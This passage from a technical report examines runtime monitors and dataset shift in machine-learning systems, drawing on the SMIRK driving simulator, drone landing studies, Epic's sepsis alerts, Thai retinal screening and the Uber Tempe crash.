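The rule about rejected objects makes these misses more serious. A limit on five-frame sequences allows one missed frame because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later. But if the autoencoder rejects a pedestrian in the first frame, SMIRK will not brake for that pedestrian in any later frame.

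### Results in driving tests

For the driving tests, the developers described each scenario by features such as the figure, its speed and the car's speed. This gave 2,430 possible combinations with pedestrians and 324 with shapes. They selected 25 pedestrian combinations and 13 shape combinations, enough to include every pair of values, and repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%.

SMIRK braked in the first possible frame in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a shape. It avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres from a car travelling at 11 metres per second, and braking cut the speed at impact to about 3 metres per second. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second when it hit them. Both tests count as passes because the criterion was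 that SMIRK starts to brake.

These tests could easily have missed the problem with the construction worker. Only three of the 25 scenarios place him within 50 metres at the start. If SMIRK had a 9% chance of rejecting him in each run, the three tests and their three repeats would all pass about 57% of the time. Covering every pair of values ensures variety but provides too few repetitions to measure a failure rate.

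### What an empty simulated road leaves out

The developers placed almost everything in the simulated countryside themselves, and apart from moving clouds, the background hardly changes. On a real road, YOLOv5's input would include signposts, shadows, animals and rubbish bins, some of which would look more like a person than a cube does. The developers acknowledge that this lack of variety particularly limits the negative examples, and they consider how to specify such examples for a simulator an open question.

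The shapes also make detection easy because the threshold was set using cylinders and tested on four other plain shapes. The perfect rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that the detector would reject a deer or a person-sized poster. A fairer test would set the threshold without any known outliers, for example by calibrating on held-out pedestrians, and would include objects chosen by someone who had not seen the detector. Calibrating on figures absent from the training data might also have revealed the problem with the construction worker.

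Every pedestrian had the same simulated radar signature, and every shape had a simple spherical one. The developers say that more elaborate signatures might have changed the driving results. The images for training and testing the model came from a stationary car.

Once SMIRK rejects an object, that object stays rejected, so in a scene with several objects SMIRK would have to track each one. If it confused a pedestrian with a cone it had already rejected, it would not brake for the pedestrian. Extending the ODD to two people would therefore mean redesigning part of the monitor as well as collecting more data.

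The project also removed from the record most of the information about who had contributed what, because industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. The developers accept that this weakens the work. They invited others to extend the ODD and to move SMIRK to other simulators, partly because their earlier research had found that very similar scenarios could give considerably different results in two simulators.

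### Judging a monitor by what the system does

SMIRK's driving tests always included the autoencoder, so they do not show whether the car is safer with it. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that would answer this:

- Safety gain is the safety of the system with the monitor minus its safety without.
- Residual hazard is the safety it would have with a perfect model minus its safety with the monitor.
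- Availability cost is the progress it makes on its task without the monitor minus its progress with it.

They tried the measures on a system much like SMIRK. It uses YOLOv5 to detect pedestrians for emergency braking and runs in CARLA, another driving simulator. Their monitor checks for low contrast and for bounding boxes that appear suddenly, and an alarm stops the car. They ran one scenario 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare or missing pixels, and scored the monitor in two ways.

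| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, frame by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents prevented, run by run | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three quarters of the errors in individual frames with little loss of availability, but over whole runs it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced the time the car spent moving by 80 percentage points. Availability fell so much more over whole runs because one false alarm ends the run. If 6.5% of frames raise a false alarm, one will occur about every 15 frames on average, and each run had 220 frames. Even the accident figures are optimistic, since the simulated car stops instantly.

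A monitor can also reduce safety by raising false alarms, as the autoencoder does in SMIRK. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet studied this in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022), using a drone that has to land in a city after a failure. A neural network labels each pixel of a camera image as road, building, tree and so on, and the software ranks landing zones that appear free of roads, buildings and cars. The monitor checks these zones in order, starting with the best, until it accepts one. If it rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute where it is.

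The basic monitor runs the network again on a full-resolution picture of the zone. A stricter version also rejects zones where the network is unsure whether a pixel is safe. The researchers scored each version by how much it reduced the hazard of the zone finally chosen, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results on images with shifted pixels, which imitate a camera fault:

| Monitor | Unsafe zones rejected | Safe zones rejected | Safety gain | Added time |
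|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.134 | 2.3 seconds |
| Strictest | 82.1% | 26.7% | 0.053 | 42.2 seconds |

The strictest monitor caught more unsafe zones but gave less than half the safety gain. Each time it rejected a good zone, the drone had to use a worse one or open its parachute over whatever was below. But on images with altered brightness, one of the stricter versions had a slightly higher safety gain than the basic one.

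The group's earlier work, *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), set the requirements for such a system and tried a first monitor. The monitor rejected large areas of road that the network had overlooked, but it still missed many regions containing roads.

SMIRK's developers could calculate a safety gain from the autoencoder by repeating their driving tests with it switched off. They would also have to decide how many ghost-braking incidents are as bad as one missed pedestrian, a figure the safety case doesn't include. Enough runs with the construction worker might show that the autoencoder reduces safety for him but improves it for anyone following the car too closely, a difference that an average over all pedestrians would hide.

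### Linking confidence to the ODD

The autoencoder had shown promise in detecting nightfall or fog across the whole image, but SMIRK's developers gave up that ability when they limited its input to a single object. SMIRK therefore has a novelty detector but no comparable check that the car is still inside its ODD. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) focuses on that missing check, using the example of a self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians while moving.

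The analysis starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and works backwards to the conditions that could cause it, including rain, fog, poor light and high speed. Each condition has measurable levels, so heavy rain means at least 0.77 cm an hour, and the worst level of fog means visibility below 60 metres. The resulting tree of causes becomes a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. Other variables represent how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios, how uncertain the model is and how thoroughly the developers tested it.

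While the car drives, the network calculates a confidence score from the current conditions measured by the car's sensors. If it starts to rain and the data contain few rainy scenes, confidence should fall even if the model's outputs look normal. This connects a data audit directly to a runtime monitor, which SMIRK does not do.

The score is only as good as the tables used to calculate it, and experts fill in most of these at first. The measure of data coverage is also weak because it is just the share of images that show any relevant scenario. A dataset of 10,000 pictures of the same relevant scenario would score 100%.

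Developers can refine the limits of the ODD by having a program learn rules from simulated drives, but the learned rules can be strange. Under the rules in the published example, a car driving at higher speeds in very heavy rain is inside its ODD when visibility is below about 2.6 km and outside it when visibility is better. An engineer would probably reject that rule immediately, which is a good reason to have one review the rules before the car uses them.

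Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance built a working demonstration in CARLA that displays the confidence score as the weather changes. They do not report how often a low score preceded a detection error or whether acting on a low score prevented any collisions, so it is unknown how much using the score improves safety or reduces the system's availability.

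## Records from deployed systems

In an experiment, researchers choose how many inputs are unfamiliar, and nobody has to act on an alarm. In a deployed system, an alarm may require a patient to travel to another clinic or a car to brake. A few deployments are documented well enough to trace which assumption about the data failed and who noticed. Some of these systems received inputs unlike those in the developer's tests, while others failed on ordinary inputs because of their design.

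### Photographs too poor to grade

Around 4.5 million people in Thailand have diabetes, which puts them at risk of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The country has about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, and results can take up to ten weeks. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, Google Health equipped 11 clinics with a deep-learning system that could give results in under ten minutes with over 90% accuracy.

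The developers had already tested this kind of model on Thai patients. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) used 25,326 images from Thailand's own screening programme. But the study analysed only gradable images, so its results apply to clinics only when their photographs are good enough to grade.

The system's runtime monitor for this assumption rejected any image below a set quality. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the monitor rejected more than a fifth of the images. Clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed the nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).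 They describe a tension between the model's quality thresholds and the image quality that a clinic with few resources can achieve. Some nurses lost time trying to retake or edit rejected images that they believed showed healthy eyes.

The check may well have worked as its developers intended, since a blurred picture can hide early signs of disease. Most of the harm came from the fallback. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the team changed the fallback during the study so that eye specialists reviewed each ungradable image alongside the patient's medical records and referred the patient only if necessary. This made a false alarm much less of a burden on the patient without changing the model.

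Rejecting images also sent work back to the specialists. Thailand aims to screen 2.7 million people with diabetes each year, 60% of the total. If every clinic rejected a fifth of its images and nurses took one photograph of each eye, at least 20% of patients would have a rejected image, and up to 40% if the two photographs never failed together. Even 20% would mean 540,000 reviews a year, or 2,700 for each specialist.

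The rejected fifth includes both images that nobody could have graded and images that a specialist could have read, so it is not a false positive rate. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system referred 31.5% of them, but this figure also combines referrals for different reasons, which were eye disease, low visual acuity and ungradable images.

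The model itself performed well in the study's clinics. It detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening retinopathy, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who also read every image, and its specificity was about the same as theirs. The specialists read the images as a safety measure, so the results don't show what would happen if a clinic relied on the system alone.

### A sepsis alert during the first wave of COVID-19

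Epic Systems, a supplier of medical-record software, released a model in 2018 that scores every hospital patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. The University of Michigan's hospital turned the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many.

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to a medical journal, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chairs the hospital committee that made the decision. By their account, this was partly a concept shift, because a fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection now often came from a virus.

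Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. The table gives daily figures for all 24 hospitals combined, with at most one alert counted per patient per day.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days before the first COVID-19 case | 10,189 | 894 | 8.8% |
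| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |

Part of the increase occurred because hospitals cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were gone. If only patients without alerts had left, there would still have been about 894 alerts a day, and the share would have risen to 13.5% by the week beginning on day 21. It reached 20.5%, so the model must also have given more patients high scores.

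The counts don't show whether the extra alerts were wrong. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts at Michigan spurious, but Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They note that more than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so an alert could have correctly identified a patient in danger. It might still have been unhelpful, because many hospitals' procedures for responding to sepsis alerts are designed for bacterial infections. An influx of sicker patients would also have produced more alerts without any concept shift. The evidence for a concept shift is therefore mostly the judgement of the clinicians who were there.

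A chart of the share of patients with an alert might have drawn attention to the change sooner than the nurses did. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. It left that range in the week beginning on day 7, so the hospitals could have seen the change by the end of the second week, at least a week before Michigan acted. The number of alerts was still within its earlier range that week because patient numbers were falling. Plotting the share requires no labels and no access to the model's internals.

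That comparison favors the chart, because a single hospital's figures would vary more than the total for 24, and because it is easy to choose a good limit after seeing the data. Like the batch alarm on the Canadian chest X-rays, the chart could not have shown whether the model was making more mistakes, and someone would still have had to examine the patients to find out.

### Ordinary patients and the wrong target

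Switching off the alert also removed any help it gave to patients with bacterial sepsis, though evidence from before the pandemic suggests it gave little. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 stays at the same hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model's AUROC was 0.63.

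The model generated alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, so about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Alerting on a random 18% of stays would have caught about 460 cases. An alert also helps only if the staff haven't already acted, and the patient had not received antibiotics in time in only 183 of the cases the model caught, which is one potentially useful alert for every 38 stays with an alert.

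None of this required unusual patients. The most likely cause is the data Epic used to define sepsis, although accounts of the definition differ. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic relied on billing codes alone. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) says the definition was based on sepsis-related treatment and care. Either way, the labels record what hospitals did about sepsis, which may not show when a patient became ill. Payment rates can also affect billing records. Finlayson and colleagues mention that higher payments for sepsis led to a measurable rise in documented diagnoses.

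Including antibiotics among the model's inputs made this worse. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they suspect sepsis, so a model that detects this suspicion can score well in a test that counts late predictions while giving the doctor little new information. *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that Epic's fact sheet gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan researchers left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened, which may explain part of the difference between Epic's figure and theirs.

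An auditor could have found this fault before release by asking when each input becomes available and who decides its value. Novelty detection could not have caught it, because the patients were ordinary.

Most of the Michigan alerts had been false even in 2019, so the hospital had reason to reconsider the alert before any dataset shift occurred. The pandemic probably made the burden on nurses intolerable, since they had more alerts and less time to deal with them. Finlayson and colleagues use the alert as an extreme example of dataset shift, which may leave the impression that it had worked well until the pandemic.

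Results at one hospital don't transfer reliably to another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that earlier external tests of Epic's first sepsis model gave AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Different definitions of sepsis may explain some of that spread, but the model was the same everywhere. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes it as a regression with fixed coefficients.

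Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it further on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. They chose a threshold for each system that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

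| Health system | AUROC | Threshold (0 to 100) | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. After the switch, the hospitals kept calculating the old version's scores without showing them to staff, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. The old version's AUROC at these hospitals ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

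The thresholds differ widely even though every system had tuned the model on its own records. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The last column shows a limit on the evidence, much like the gradable images in Thailand. Epic recommends ignoring scores in the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't ready, so the researchers excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. At Michigan, these patients made up almost a third of all sepsis cases, and the model could not have given a usable warning for any of them.

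Hospitals that need better evidence do not automatically get it. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, compared with 95 using the new one. In the hospital survey, roughly four in ten hospitals with predictive models had not reported a local accuracy test, which is more worrying in light of these results.

### A pedestrian on a mapped road

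On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

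The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. It first classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian. It did not predict that she would cross the car's path, and it concluded that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' explanation that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The developers had in effect assumed that people cross only where they are allowed to. Arizona law forbade the pedestrian to cross where she did, and signs on the central reservation told people to use the crosswalk, but decorative brickwork there looked like a path leading to the road.

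A check on location, weather and light would have raised no alarm, because the scene was almost entirely within the conditions Uber had chosen. The car drove itself only on routes that Uber had mapped, and it was on its second lap of one of them. The road was dry and had street lighting. In June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on that stretch over 24 hours, although a nearby musical event probably raised the number and the count does not show how many crossed the road. A person on foot there was uncommon but foreseeable.

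A novelty detector might have flagged a woman with a bicycle seen from the side, but it is unclear whether this would have helped. The system had already classified her as an unknown object at one point, which is a kind of abstention, and it didn't slow down in response. Its repeated changes of classification could also have served as a warning, because they showed that it had not reliably identified what it was tracking.

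Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving. That system would not brake in an emergency just to reduce the force of a collision it could no longer avoid, and relied on the driver instead. If it had braked when it recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have hit her at about 33 km/h instead of 63, assuming the brakes took 0.3 seconds to respond and then slowed the car by 7 metres per second every second.

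The driver, who was the last fallback, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down from about six seconds before the impact until about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid it or reduce its force.

But people who supervise automation that usually works predictably become inattentive, and the NTSB lists Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers as contributing causes. The company had recently cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. It had a camera pointing at the driver but rarely checked the recordings. A safety case that relied on the driver needed evidence that drivers stayed alert, which Uber could have collected from those recordings.

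After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time and made Volvo's emergency braking available during tests. These changes help with many kinds of driving software errors, including unforeseen ones. Uber also told investigators that its new software would have recognised the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is much weaker evidence of improved safety, because the developers knew about this crash when they changed the software, so it doesn't show how the new version would handle a different unusual crossing. For this reason, AMLAS calls for keeping verification cases from the developers.

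A single crash also cannot show how often the software misjudged people without hitting them. Those errors would be far more common than deaths and would have been a better guide to whether the system was ready for public roads.

### Successful monitoring and missing records

Detailed accounts of monitors that worked are harder to find. The most promising recent example is Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, which describes a trial where a cloud-based system processed mammograms from working clinics. The researchers tested automatic checks of whether each case was eligible and monitored the images for distribution shifts. They also tracked the recall rate, which in screening is the share of women called back for more tests, and adjusted the model's threshold to suit local conditions.

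This approach can correct a model that calls back too many women at one clinic, a problem much like the sepsis model's different thresholds. But if a new scanner makes healthy tissue look suspicious, raising the threshold to restore the usual recall rate may hide real cancers. And if cancer has become more common among the women attending, keeping the recall rate steady would be a mistake. Someone needs to find out why the rate changed before adjusting the threshold, and that takes confirmed diagnoses, which may arrive months later.

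Google Research reports that cancer detection rose from 7.54 to 9.33 cases per 1,000 women, but this result comes from a separate assessment of the model's accuracy and doesn't show whether the monitoring helped. Showing that would require knowing how often the monitoring raised an alarm, how many of those alarms were justified, and what the clinic would have missed without the monitoring.

Some shifts can be caught without a statistical detector. In their letter, Finlayson and colleagues give a checklist of causes, many of which are decisions that someone in the hospital makes on a known date, such as buying a different scanner, moving to new diagnostic codes, or updating the record software in a way that changes the meaning of a field. They recommend that technical staff report such changes to the people responsible for the model, and that a hospital run a model silently in a new setting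 before showing its output to clinicians. For changes without a known date, such as a new disease, they want clinicians to have an easy way to report that something looks wrong, as Michigan's nurses did.

The published cases cannot be used to estimate how often monitors fail, because failures are plausibly more likely to be published than successes. A death on a public road leads to an official investigation, while a correct alarm may lead only to a maintenance ticket. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 deployed systems each encounter a harmful shift and their monitors catch 900. If half of the 100 misses are published but only 2% of the catches are, there will be 50 published failures and 18 published successes. Nearly three quarters of the published cases would be failures, although the monitors missed only 10% of the shifts.

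Other failures never reach the record because nobody recognises them. When Epic's model missed a patient with sepsis, staff saw that the patient had become ill but didn't see a software error. Researchers found the 1,709 missed cases only by applying their own definition of sepsis to the records. The absence of such failures from the record makes monitors and models look better than they are, and there is no way to tell from published cases how far this bias offsets the other one.

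The sources also overlap. Karandeep Singh co-wrote the letter and all three studies of Epic's model by Wong and colleagues, so the four are not independent accounts of what happened at Michigan. Google developed the Thai screening system, employed the researcher who led the fieldwork and helped to fund the later clinical study. These ties do not make the findings wrong, and the fieldwork researchers were candid about the rejected images. These deployments are well documented largely because a university hospital or a large company chose to study them. A small clinic that bought the same software would probably lack both the staff and the data to study it.
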